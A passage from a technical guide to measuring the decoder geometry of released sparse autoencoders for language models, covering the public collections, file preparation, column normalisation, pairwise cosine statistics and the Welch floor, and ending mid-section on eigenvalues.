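# Measuring and comparing the decoder geometry of released sparse autoencoders for language models

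## Sparse autoencoders, their decoder matrices and the collections released so far

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a weighted sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, use SAEs to break that activity into pieces a person can label. The learned directions are the columns of the SAE's decoder matrix. Several groups have released large collections of SAEs since 2024, so anyone can download the decoders and study how their columns lie relative to one another without running the language model.

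Most people who study SAEs depend on these public collections, because training at scale takes a lot of compute and storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that producing its collection took more than a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and involved writing about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. This vector is called the activation, and it has d entries, where d is the activation dimension. Much SAE work concerns the residual stream, which *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) describes as the activation that runs through every block of the model while each sublayer adds to it. The sublayers are attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP,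 which transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers also train SAEs on attention and MLP outputs.

Single coordinates of these vectors are hard to interpret because one coordinate often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) briefly describes one proposed explanation, superposition. Under this hypothesis, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as being in French.

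He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, break the hypothesis into four claims:

- an activation decomposes into independent, interpretable features;
- each feature is a direction, and the magnitude along it gives the feature's strength;
- only a few features are present at any one time;
- there are more features than dimensions.

They call this a valuable framework while acknowledging published counterexamples. SAE training returns a full set of decoder columns whether or not the four claims hold for the model, so the existence of the columns is not evidence for the hypothesis.

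### Why the directions have to overlap

Two directions are orthogonal when they meet at a right angle, which makes their inner product zero. If all of a model's features were orthogonal, the inner product of the activation with one feature's direction would give that feature's strength, with no contribution from the others.

A d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually orthogonal directions. Suppose mutually orthogonal unit vectors φ₁, φ₂, … satisfy c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … = 0. Taking the inner product of both sides with any φ_j gives c_j = 0, so the vectors are linearly independent, and a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors. If the number of directions F exceeds d, at least two of them must therefore have a nonzero inner product.

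*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) uses the smallest interesting case as an example, three unit vectors in a plane spaced at 120°. Their coordinates are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), and every pair has inner product −1/2. If only feature 2 is active, at strength 1, the activation's inner products with the three vectors are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. The two values of −1/2 are cross-talk, the contribution of one feature to the readout of another. They are harmless here because a threshold of, say, 1/4 still picks out the right feature. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the inner products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and the same threshold still works. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel to zero, and the activation is the same as if no feature were active.

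Overlap is therefore tolerable as long as few features are active together, which is why the hypothesis pairs superposition with sparsity. Rearranging the vectors does not remove the overlap. If φ₁ and φ₂ are at right angles, the squared inner products of the third vector with them sum to exactly 1, whatever its angle. The general lower limit on mean-square cross-talk is the Welch floor, derived in a later section.

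### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit is a latent. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues, an SAE with F latents processes an activation x in two steps:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has F rows and d columns, so it turns the d numbers of x into F numbers, one per latent. The activation function σ then makes these non-negative and sets most of them to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and F columns, and it turns the sparse list back into a vector of the original size. With columns of length one, the second step is the same as

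x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + … + f_F(x)φ_F

where φ_i, the feature direction of latent i, is column i of the decoder. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors so that x̂ comes close to x in squared error while few entries of f(x) are non-zero. Some releases scale the columns to length one and others may not, a matter for the next section. The matrix of unit-length columns is the dictionary, Φ.

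Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for what an SAE learns and "feature" for the concepts that supposedly make up the model's own representation. Older papers use "feature" for both. Separate words are useful because a latent may correspond to one feature, a mixture of several, or none.

Three choices of σ account for the main public collections and their forerunners:

- **ReLU** sets negative entries to zero, and early SAEs added a penalty on the sum of the entries to keep the list sparse.
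- **TopK** keeps the K largest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** passes an entry through unchanged if it exceeds a positive threshold, which training usually sets separately for each latent, and otherwise sets it to zero.

A common variant, BatchTopK, spends one budget across a whole batch of tokens, so that some tokens get more latents than others.

### Width, feature load and operating sparsity

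Three numbers besides d describe the size of a dictionary and how densely an SAE uses it. The width F is the number of columns. The feature load F/d is the number of directions per dimension, which papers usually list as the "expansion factor". The operating sparsity, written k or L0, is the number of latents active on a typical token, which is the K of the activation function for a TopK SAE and an average over some body of text for a JumpReLU SAE.

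*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the collection that Alibaba's Qwen team built for its own models, includes dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B. That model has d = 2,048 and its dictionaries have F = 32,768, so the load is 32,768 / 2,048 = 16. Each decoder contains about 67 million numbers, and at most 2,048 of its columns, one in sixteen, can be mutually orthogonal. The team released versions with k = 50 and k = 100. At k = 50, only 0.15% of the latents contribute to any one reconstruction, and 50 is also small compared with the 2,048 dimensions.

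Models of very different sizes can have the same activation dimension d. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only part of its weights on each token), has about eighteen times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, but both have a d of 2,048. The two sets of dictionaries for Qwen3-30B-A3B have loads of 16 and 64.

### The public collections

Gemma Scope was the first very large open collection. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, plus three layers of the 27-billion model. Lieberum and colleagues released the weights of more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions that differ only in sparsity. The 2B model has SAEs with widths of 16K and 64K at every layer and site, and the 9B model has 16K and 128K. Other widths, up to about a million latents, exist only at selected residual-stream layers. He, Shu and colleagues list expansion factors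 from 4.6 to 36.6 for the collection, but this range leaves out the widest SAEs, since a million latents on the 2B model gives an expansion factor of roughly 455.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, on 19 December 2025, for all sizes of Gemma 3. According to the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the collection includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer and sublayer. A transcoder has the same two matrices as an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its decoder columns lie in the space of MLP outputs. The model card for the instruction-tuned 4B model, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists widths of 16k, 64k, 256k and 1m for the residual stream and recommends 64k and 256k for general use.

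Llama Scope has the most regular design. He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 dictionaries, covering four positions in each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B at two widths. They trained with TopK at K = 50, then replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold, so about 50 latents are active on average instead of exactly 50 for every input. This change makes the released dictionaries JumpReLU SAEs.

*Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) covers only the residual stream, at every layer of seven models. Its 14 groups of weights contain 544 dictionaries, counting each layer separately. All the models except Qwen3.5-27B are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

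The dictionaries from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, are much smaller and are valuable for how well they isolate single variables. Borobia and colleagues used a series for Pythia-160m that varies the width while keeping the layer and k fixed. They also used two sets for SmolLM2-135M. EleutherAI trained one on the real model and the other on a copy with random weights, using the same recipe, data and ten layers. No other collection here includes such a control.

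Two more sets of SAEs date from 2026. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe JumpReLU SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, at widths of 16K and 65K and L0 of 80 or 160. They promised the weights "in the coming months", so prospective users should check that the weights are available. An individual upload, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, offers TopK dictionaries for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, with 40,960 latents and k = 50. Unlike the general-purpose collections, it was trained only on code.

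| Collection | Models | Layers and sites | Widths (F) | Activation function | Operating sparsity | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B, 27B | Every layer of 2B and 9B: attention heads, MLP output, residual stream. Three layers of 27B: residual stream | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU | Several L0 values per site and width | Lieberum and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Every layer and sublayer, plus transcoders | 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M (4B residual stream) | JumpReLU | Target L0 of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 (4B) | *Gemma Scope 2*; Google; activation function from He, Wang and colleagues |
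| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Every layer: residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 32K, 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 50 on average | He, Shu and colleagues |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Every layer: residual stream | 32K, 64K, 80K, 128K | TopK | 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| EleutherAI, Pythia-160m | Pythia-160m | One layer in the width series | 4K to 64K (loads 5.3 to 85.3) | TopK | 64 | Borobia and colleagues |
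| EleutherAI, SmolLM2-135M | SmolLM2-135M and a randomly initialised copy | Ten layers | 36K (load 64) | TopK | Same for both sets | Borobia and colleagues |

These widths are multiples of 1,024, so 64K and 65K are the same width (65,536), as are 128K and 131K (131,072). Secondary tables are less reliable than the releases. For example, the comparison by He, Wang and colleagues lists a 128K width for Gemma Scope 2 that is not on Google's model card, and omits the million-latent width. Taking d from the decoder's shape is also safer than taking it from the model's hidden size. The attention SAEs in Gemma Scope work on the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, before the model projects them back to the residual stream, and the length of that vector can differ from the hidden size.

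### What a decoder alone can show, and what needs activations

The decoder alone is enough to compute every inner product between columns (about 537 million pairs in the Qwen3-1.7B example), the frame operator ΦΦᵀ, and any statistic built from them. Borobia and colleagues did this for 24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from another language model, without loading a model or collecting activations, and each dictionary took seconds. The example decoder takes up about 270 megabytes at 32-bit precision, whereas Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one site and layer of Gemma 2 9B.

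Decoder geometry alone does not show what a direction represents. He, Shu and colleagues started from a latent that responds to historical catastrophes and used inner products between decoder columns to find its nearest neighbours. To learn that these neighbours concerned wars, pandemics and natural disasters, the team had to collect the passages on which each latent was most active and have GPT-4o describe them.

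Activations are also needed to measure how well an SAE reconstructs its input, how much the language model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original, and how often each latent fires. A dead latent, which never fires on the data, cannot be identified from the decoder because its column looks like any other. Sparsity is a published setting for a TopK SAE, but it depends on the text for a JumpReLU SAE. When He, Shu and colleagues ran their SAEs on documents several times longer than those used in training, the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55.

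Finally, a decoder doesn't show which latents fire together. A modest overlap between two columns will disturb many readings if their latents often fire on the same token, while a heavy overlap may cause no trouble if they never do. Borobia and colleagues show that, for linear readouts with the gain on each feature set to one, the expected squared error from cross-talk depends on the readout, the dictionary and the second moments of the feature strengths (how large they are and how they vary together), which have to be estimated from activations.

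## Preparing a released decoder for measurement

The numbers in a decoder file depend partly on choices that have no effect on what the SAE computes, such as the length of each column. Some geometric statistics change with those choices, so two people can download the same file and report different results. The following steps fix the choices and leave a record of them:

1. Record where the file came from and its SHA-256 hash.
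2. Orient the matrix so that it has d rows and F columns.
3. Convert it to 64-bit numbers and check that its rank is d.
4. Find out how the release scaled its activations and columns.
5. Rescale every column to length one, keeping a list of the original lengths.
6. Count duplicate columns.
7. Decide whether to measure every column or only those whose latents fire on a stated dataset.

Two statistics, both derived later, show why this matters. The leverage of column i, h_i = φ_iᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φ_i, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how poorly the other columns can replace it. The geometry ratio is the least mean-square cross-talk a decoder admits, divided by the Welch floor:

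R_geom = d / (F(F − d)) × (1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + … + 1/h_F − F)

It equals 1 exactly when all the leverages are equal.

### Identifying the file

A SHA-256 hash identifies a checkpoint file by a short code computed from its bytes, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Borobia and colleagues recorded the hash of every checkpoint they analysed. Names are less reliable because releases follow different naming conventions. *Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers of Qwen3-1.7B from 1 to 28, whereas Borobia and colleagues number those of SmolLM2 from 0. "L0" means the first layer in their table but the sparsity in a Qwen-Scope file name.

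Labels can also be approximate. The Pythia-160m dictionary that Borobia and colleagues call "4k" has 4,084 columns in their table, not 4,096. Sparsity also depends on the text used to measure it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two Gemma Scope SAEs labelled 36 and 70 averaged 38.3 and 76.1 active latents on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It is best to take d and F from the matrix itself and to cite the source of the sparsity figure.

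### Orienting the matrix

Many programs treat activations as row vectors and store the transpose of the decoder. Papers are not always reliable about the decoder's orientation either. He, Shu and colleagues define the Llama Scope decoder as d × F. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the shape as F × d but call the columns the feature directions. These conflict, because each column of an F × d matrix has F entries, while a feature direction has d.

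Since F is larger than d in all the collections described above, the decoder matrix should have more columns than rows. This test does not rule out loading the encoder by mistake, because an encoder has the same shape as a transposed decoder. The two can also have similar values, since He, Shu and colleagues initialized each SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder. The parameter's name in the file is usually enough to tell them apart. If it isn't, running a few activations through the SAE will identify the decoder, since swapping the matrices should ruin the reconstruction.

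### Checking rank and precision

Leverage requires the inverse of the frame operator ΦΦᵀ, which exists only if the columns of Φ span all d dimensions, meaning that Φ has rank d. The rank is the number of singular values clearly above rounding error. The d singular values of Φ measure how strongly the columns cover each of d perpendicular directions.

The leverages sum to d because each of the d directions contributes exactly 1, however small its singular value. If only rounding error remains in a direction, that error determines how its unit of leverage is divided among the columns.

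Rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4% in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which He, Shu and colleagues ran their computations. Converting a bfloat16 file to 64 bits does not restore the lost digits, but it prevents further loss. This matters because forming ΦΦᵀ squares the singular values, so one that is a thousandth of the largest becomes a millionth of the largest, close to the limit of 32-bit precision.

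Preprocessing can also remove a dimension. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, users of OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 must first subtract the mean of each input vector's coordinates from every coordinate. The coordinates then sum to zero, so all the inputs lie in a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. Reconstructing them doesn't require the missing direction, so one of the decoder's singular values may be much smaller than the rest.

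If the rank r is below d, the pseudoinverse can replace the inverse, and r should then replace d in R_geom, the Welch floor and the random control. Two quick checks catch most programming errors: the leverages must sum to the rank, and R_geom cannot be less than 1. Borobia and colleagues included a check like the second in their code, and it never failed in 720 tests on random matrices.

### How releases scale activations and columns

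A column can have any length without changing the SAE's output if the latent's activation is scaled inversely. For example, doubling φ_i and halving f_i(x) leaves their product the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that if the training loss penalises the sum of the activations, an SAE can reduce the penalty indefinitely by shrinking its activations and lengthening its columns, without becoming any sparser. They therefore hold every column at length one throughout training.

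He, Shu and colleagues let the lengths of the decoder columns vary during training and ranked latents by activation times column length. After training, they divided each column by its length and multiplied the matching encoder row and bias by that length, so the released columns have length one.

Before training, He, Shu and colleagues multiplied all the activations at a given site by one number, chosen so that their average length was √d, which is 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then adjusted the released weights to work on the original activations. This adjustment left the SAE decoders unchanged but multiplied each transcoder decoder by a single factor, which disappears when the columns are rescaled to length one.

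*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope weights directly. For OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the user has to subtract the coordinate mean from each input vector, normalise the result, and subtract the decoder bias before encoding. These steps matter little when measuring the decoder alone, except that subtracting the mean removes one dimension, but they are essential when running the SAE to find dead latents.

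### Rescaling columns to length one

It is worth computing all F column lengths before dividing by them, whatever the documentation says, because a column of length zero has no direction and one very close to zero may be mostly rounding error after rescaling. Both kinds should be counted and reported.

The rescaled matrix should be a separate copy, and anyone who later runs the SAE should use the original file, because rescaling only the decoder breaks the reconstruction. The encoder can be adjusted to match, but this is easy to get wrong. In a JumpReLU SAE, the latent's threshold must also be multiplied by the column's old length. In a TopK SAE that ranks latents by activation alone, the adjustment can change which latents are selected.

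The three vectors at 120° from the previous section show what happens without a declared scale. At length one, ΦΦᵀ is 3/2 times the identity matrix, so each vector has leverage 1 ÷ 3/2 = 2/3. The reciprocals sum to 4.5, which gives

R_geom = 2/(3 × 1) × (4.5 − 3) = 1.

Now halve the first vector to (1/2, 0) and leave all three directions as they are. The frame operator becomes diagonal with entries 3/4 and 3/2. The first vector's leverage falls to (1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3, and that of each of the others rises to 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6. The reciprocals now sum to 5.4, and

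R_geom = 2/3 × (5.4 − 3) = 1.6.

The directions have not changed, but the ratio has risen from its minimum to above 1.2018, the highest value in the survey by Borobia and colleagues. They warn that shrinking a few columns of a random matrix can raise its ratio by more than the excess they found in any trained dictionary. They therefore rescale the columns of every decoder and control to unit length before computing anything.

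### What cosines and leverage ignore

The cosine of two columns is their inner product divided by both lengths, so column length doesn't affect it. It still depends on the coordinates of the activation space. Stretching the first axis of the plane by a factor of two changes the three cosines in the example from −0.5 each to about −0.76, −0.76 and 0.14.

Leverage behaves the other way round. If an invertible matrix A maps every column φ_i to Aφ_i, the frame operator becomes AΦΦᵀAᵀ, and the new leverage is

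φ_iᵀAᵀ(AΦΦᵀAᵀ)⁻¹Aφ_i = φ_iᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φ_i,

which is the old one. After the stretch, all three vectors still have leverage 2/3.

However, the stretched vectors no longer have length one. Rescaling them to length one changes the leverages to 7/15, 23/30 and 23/30, and raises R_geom to about 1.17. Borobia and colleagues describe their ratio as invariant to any invertible transformation of the coordinates. This is true if the columns are scaled to length one before the transformation and not rescaled afterwards, but not if someone receives a transformed decoder and rescales its columns to length one, as is usual.

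| Change to the decoder | Cosines | Leverage and R_geom |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the whole matrix by one non-zero number | Same | Same |
| Rotate the activation space | Same | Same |
| Multiply columns by different positive numbers | Same | Change |
| Reverse one column | Its cosines change sign | Same |
| Apply an invertible map that stretches some directions more than others | Change | Same |
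| Apply such a map, then rescale columns to length one | Change | Change |

A difference in preprocessing can look like a difference in geometry. If one team trains on raw activations and another first rescales each coordinate separately, their decoders aren't directly comparable, even if both have columns of length one. Any reported measurement should state the coordinates in which the columns have that length.

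### Duplicate columns

R_geom cannot detect duplicates. Borobia and colleagues demonstrate this with a dictionary made of several copies of the same d perpendicular unit vectors. Every leverage is d/F, so R_geom is exactly 1, the best possible score, even though no readout can identify which copy of a vector is active.

Individual leverages don't help much in finding exact copies either. A column with an exact copy elsewhere in the dictionary has a leverage of at most 1/2, but in a dictionary with a load of 16 the average leverage is only 1/16, so most columns would be below that limit even without a copy.

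The program has to find duplicates from the cosines. For each column, it finds the largest cosine with any other column and flags values above a stated cut-off, such as 0.999. It can work through the matrix in blocks, so the full F × F table never has to fit in memory. Cosines near −1 need separate treatment because latent activations cannot be negative. Two opposite columns therefore change the activation in opposite directions and are not duplicates, even though leverage does not depend on a column's sign.

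If duplicates are deleted without saying so, the reported statistics describe a different dictionary from the one released. It is better to report the number of duplicates and, if there are more than a few, give the statistics with and without the extra copies.

### Dead latents

The column of a dead latent is never added to a reconstruction, but it is still part of ΦΦᵀ and has leverage. Because the total leverage is fixed at d, including the dead column reduces the combined leverage of the other columns by exactly the dead column's leverage.

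Suppose one SAE has the three columns at 120°, and a second has the same three latents plus a dead one with column (−1, 0). Both produce the same output on every input in the data, but the dead column changes the leverages of the three live columns from 2/3 each to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and its own leverage is 0.4. R_geom rises from 1 to about 1.08. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the widest dictionaries are the most likely to be affected.

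Dead latents can also move the ratio towards 1. Decoder columns start out random, and the reconstruction error provides no gradient to the column of a latent that never fires. A dictionary with many latents that died early could therefore resemble a random control more than its live columns do.

Published rates of dead latents are of limited use. He, Shu and colleagues considered it satisfactory for around 10% of latents to stay silent over 100,000 tokens, and allowed that the share might be higher in larger SAEs. This figure was a guide for training Llama Scope, not a measured rate for each dictionary, and it includes very rare latents as well as failed ones. Borobia and colleagues mention finding no dead latents in SAEs they had trained for an earlier study, with a load of 8 and k = 64, but that result does not apply to other groups' releases at loads of 16 or 64.

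The number of tokens matters a great deal when checking whether a latent ever fires. If tokens were independent, a latent that never fired on N of them would have a firing rate below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 100,000 tokens, that is about one in 33,000. Real tokens come in documents and are not independent, so the evidence is weaker. At the length He, Shu and colleagues used for training, 100,000 tokens is about 98 documents. Their wider dictionary for layer 15 has a latent that fires only on text about Brexit, and a sample of 98 documents could easily include nothing about Brexit.

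The number of latents that appear dead also depends on the text used. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) counts dead latents separately for each part of speech in an artificial language, and notes that such a count includes both latents that never fire and latents that fire only on other parts of speech. Similarly, a count on English prose would probably overstate the number of dead latents in a dictionary trained on code.

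### All columns or only the active ones

Measuring all columns requires only the decoder file, so anyone with a file that has the same hash can reproduce the result. This result describes the matrix as released, including columns the SAE may never use. Measuring only active columns comes closer to describing what the SAE does, but the result also depends on the dataset. Measuring all columns is a reasonable default for a single dictionary. When comparing dictionaries of different widths, measuring only active columns is worth the extra work because dead columns may be more common at one end of the range.

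Anyone who measures active columns should state the text used, the number of tokens, the minimum number of firings required and which tokens were left out. He, Shu and colleagues trained without the markers for the beginning and end of a text, so a latent that fires only on those markers should probably not count as active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Qwen-Scope's training left out activations with very large norms but that the exact threshold is unspecified, so users have to choose their own cut-off and report it.

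Existing records of firing rates can sometimes replace a new run. For Gemma Scope, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) took firing rates from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. For the TopK SAEs trained for the study, it computed the rates over 100 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web text.

Removing columns changes F, so the Welch floor and the matched control must be recalculated and the rank rechecked. If 10% of the columns in a 32K Llama Scope dictionary were dead, F would fall from 32,768 to about 29,491 and the load from 8 to 7.2. Using the old floor would then make R_geom about 1.6% too low. The lowest-scoring dictionary that Borobia and colleagues measured had an R_geom of 1.0055, so its entire excess over 1 is smaller than this error.

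### Matrices that only look like SAE decoders

An MLP's down-projection turns its hidden units back into a vector of length d. Like an SAE decoder, it is a wide matrix with one column per hidden unit, so code written for decoders will run on it without an error. The 16 language-model matrices in the survey by Borobia and colleagues are down-projections from LFM2.5-350M, each with d = 1,024 and F = 4,608. In one passage, the paper incorrectly counts them among 40 published SAE decoders.

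The columns of a down-projection are the directions in which the language model's own MLP hidden units write, not directions learned by an SAE. An ordinary MLP has no setting for how many units are active, although the paper's table lists an operating sparsity of 64 for these matrices. Leverage and R_geom are still well defined because neither depends on sparsity. Results for these matrices should be reported separately from those for SAEs, and any statistic that uses an operating sparsity needs a value measured from the MLP's activations.

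## Measuring overlap between pairs of features

When every column of Φ has length one, the inner product of two columns is their cosine. Entry C_ij of the matrix C = ΦᵀΦ is then the cosine of columns i and j, and the diagonal entries are 1. If we read feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with φ_i, C_ij is also the amount that feature j adds to that reading when it is active at strength 1.

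The main example in this section is a Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with d = 2,304 and F = 16,384. Its load is 7.1, and it has about 134 million distinct pairs of columns. That is too many cosines to inspect individually, so a measurement has to summarise C.

### Three summaries and what they cost

The duplicate check in the previous section already computes each column's nearest-neighbour cosine, which is its largest cosine with any other column. A histogram of these F values shows how many columns have a near copy. Finding nearly opposite columns requires a separate list of each column's most negative cosine.

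The coherence, μ, is the largest absolute cosine between any two features in the dictionary. If s features are active at strength 1, the cross-talk in any one reading is at most sμ. However, a single pair determines μ, so a coherence of 0.99 could come from one pair of near copies or from thousands.

The mean-square cosine is the average of C_ij² over all pairs with i ≠ j, and it equals the mean-square cross-talk of the readout described above. It reflects small overlaps spread over many pairs but barely changes when a few pairs overlap heavily. If the two columns in each of 100 pairs became identical in a random dictionary of the example's shape, it would rise by only 0.17%.

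The mean-square cosine is also the cheapest to compute, because the squares of all F² cosines add up to the same total as the squares of the d² entries of the frame operator Σ = ΦΦᵀ. Writing ‖Σ‖² for that total,

mean-square cosine = (‖Σ‖² − F) / (F(F − 1)).

As Borobia and colleagues note, forming Σ takes on the order of Fd² multiplications, while forming C takes F²d. Forming Σ therefore reduces the number of multiplications by a factor of F/d, which is 7 in the example and 455 for a million-latent dictionary on the same model.

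They know of no similar shortcut for the maximum, and finding the nearest neighbours also requires a pass over every pair. For the million-latent dictionary, that pass takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, or about four minutes on a processor that performs 10¹³ a second. The full matrix C would fill 4.4 terabytes at 32-bit precision, so a dictionary this wide has to be processed in blocks.

### The Welch floor

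The mean-square cosine cannot fall below a value that depends only on F and d. The proof uses the rank and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of C:

1. The diagonal of C consists of F ones, so its trace is F. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues.
2. C is the product of an F × d matrix and a d × F matrix, so its rank is at most d. It therefore has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, which it shares with Σ. Call the eigenvalues of Σ λ₁, …, λ_d.
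3. The squared entries of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues. Among d numbers that sum to F, the sum of squares is smallest when all of them equal F/d. The squared entries of C therefore add up to at least d × (F/d)² = F²/d.
4. The diagonal contributes F to this total, leaving at least F²/d − F = F(F − d)/d for the other entries. Dividing by their number, F(F − 1), gives the floor:

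W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

A dictionary reaches the floor exactly when all d eigenvalues equal F/d, which means Σ = (F/d)I. Such a dictionary is called a unit-norm tight frame. The three vectors at 120° form one, since the floor W is 1/4 for F = 3 and d = 2, and every pair has a squared cosine of 1/4. Borobia and colleagues constructed tight frames for 16 shapes, with d from 16 to 128 and loads from 2 to 16, and all matched the floor to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

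A set of vectors can reach the floor and still contain pairs with large cosines. The duplicated perpendicular vectors from the previous section also form a tight frame, so their mean-square cosine is exactly W even though their coherence is 1.

The coherence is at least √W, because the largest squared cosine cannot be smaller than the average. This bound is harder to reach than the one on the average, because every pair must then have the same absolute cosine. Tight frames with this property exist only for special combinations of F and d.

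The floor W also applies to readouts other than the columns themselves. Let G be any readout matrix with one row per feature, scaled so that each row reads its own feature's strength correctly. The diagonal entries of M = GΦ are then all 1, so M has trace F, and its rank is again at most d. The trace is at most the sum of the singular values, which is at most √d times the square root of the sum of their squares. That sum of squares equals the sum of the squared entries of M, which is therefore at least F²/d, as before.

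The scaling condition is essential because, without it, shrinking the readout is enough to lower the cross-talk. Borobia and colleagues show this for the vectors at 120° by multiplying the three rows of the readout by 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20. The largest cross-talk falls from 1/2 to 1/20, but the readings of the features themselves shrink too, and dividing each row by its own gain brings the cross-talk back to 1/2. In 36 runs without the scaling condition, gradient descent also pushed the readout towards zero, and in 25 of them at least one gain became too small to divide by.

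### What random directions give

For d = 2,304 and F = 16,384,

W = 14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383) ≈ 3.73 × 10⁻⁴,

and its square root is about 0.019. Two random directions come close to this. The squared cosines of a unit vector with d perpendicular axes sum to 1, and a random direction favours none of the axes, so the expected squared cosine of a random pair is 1/d. Its square root here is 1/48, or about 0.021.

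Dividing 1/d by W gives (F − 1)/(F − d), which is close to 1/(1 − d/F) for large F. A random code read by its own transpose should therefore have about twice the floor's cross-talk at a load of 2, and only 7% more than the floor at a load of 16. Borobia and colleagues measured this ratio on 15 random codes for each shape, and their averages for d = 128 agree with the formula:

| Load F/d | 1/(1 − d/F) | (F − 1)/(F − d) at d = 128 | Measured |
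|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 1.992 | 1.999 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.331 | 1.332 |
| 8 | 1.143 | 1.142 | 1.141 |
| 16 | 1.067 | 1.066 | 1.066 |

The formula gives 1.16 for the Gemma example, so a decoder of that size with a mean-square cosine 16% above the floor would have the same average overlap as random directions. A wider dictionary would get closer to the floor even if its directions were arranged no better. Most of the excess over the floor comes from the readout. At d = 128 and a load of 16, the best linear readout brings the same kind of random code down to 1.001 times the floor. The next section derives that readout and leverage.

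The largest absolute cosine among random directions, their coherence, is much further from its floor of √W. The cosine of a random pair is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 1/48 here. Among 134 million pairs, about one should lie more than 5.8 standard deviations from zero, so the expected coherence is about 5.8/48 = 0.12, six times the floor.

Borobia and colleagues use a bound that makes this estimate rigorous. The probability that a random pair has an absolute cosine above t is at most 2 exp(−(d − 1)t²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs gives a less than 1% chance that the coherence exceeds 0.145. A single column has only 16,383 possible neighbours, and its nearest-neighbour cosine is about 0.08 under the same normal approximation.

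| Statistic | What it detects | What it can miss | Random value for d = 2,304, F = 16,384 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour cosine | Near copies, and how many columns have one | Opposite columns | About 0.08 for a typical column | F²d |
| Coherence | The most extreme pair | Whether that pair is unusual | About 0.12 | F²d |
| Mean-square cosine | Overlap across many pairs | A small number of copies | 4.34 × 10⁻⁴ | Fd² |

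These values are useful for spotting gross departures. A formal comparison needs a matched control, which a later section discusses.

### Minimising overlap directly

An optimiser can easily reach the mean-square floor if it has no other objective. Borobia and colleagues ran gradient descent on matrices of 12 shapes, with d between 16 and 64 and loads from 2 to 16. When each column served as its own readout, all 36 runs matched the floor to four decimal places.

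Another 36 runs minimised a smooth approximation to the largest cross-talk instead. In these runs, the largest cross-talk was about 3.1 times √W, and the mean-square cross-talk averaged 1.5 times its floor. Penalising the largest cosines during training can therefore lead to a different arrangement from penalising the average square, and a study that uses either penalty should report both statistics. None of the runs involved reconstructing activations, so they do not measure how much reconstruction quality an SAE would lose by spreading its columns this evenly.

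### Eigenvalues and the participation ratio

The eigenvalues of Σ show whether overlap comes from columns crowding into a few dimensions. Each eigenvalue λ_k is the sum of the squared inner products of the columns with its unit eigenvector v_k. The eigenvalues sum to F, so if some are above the average of F/d, others are below it.

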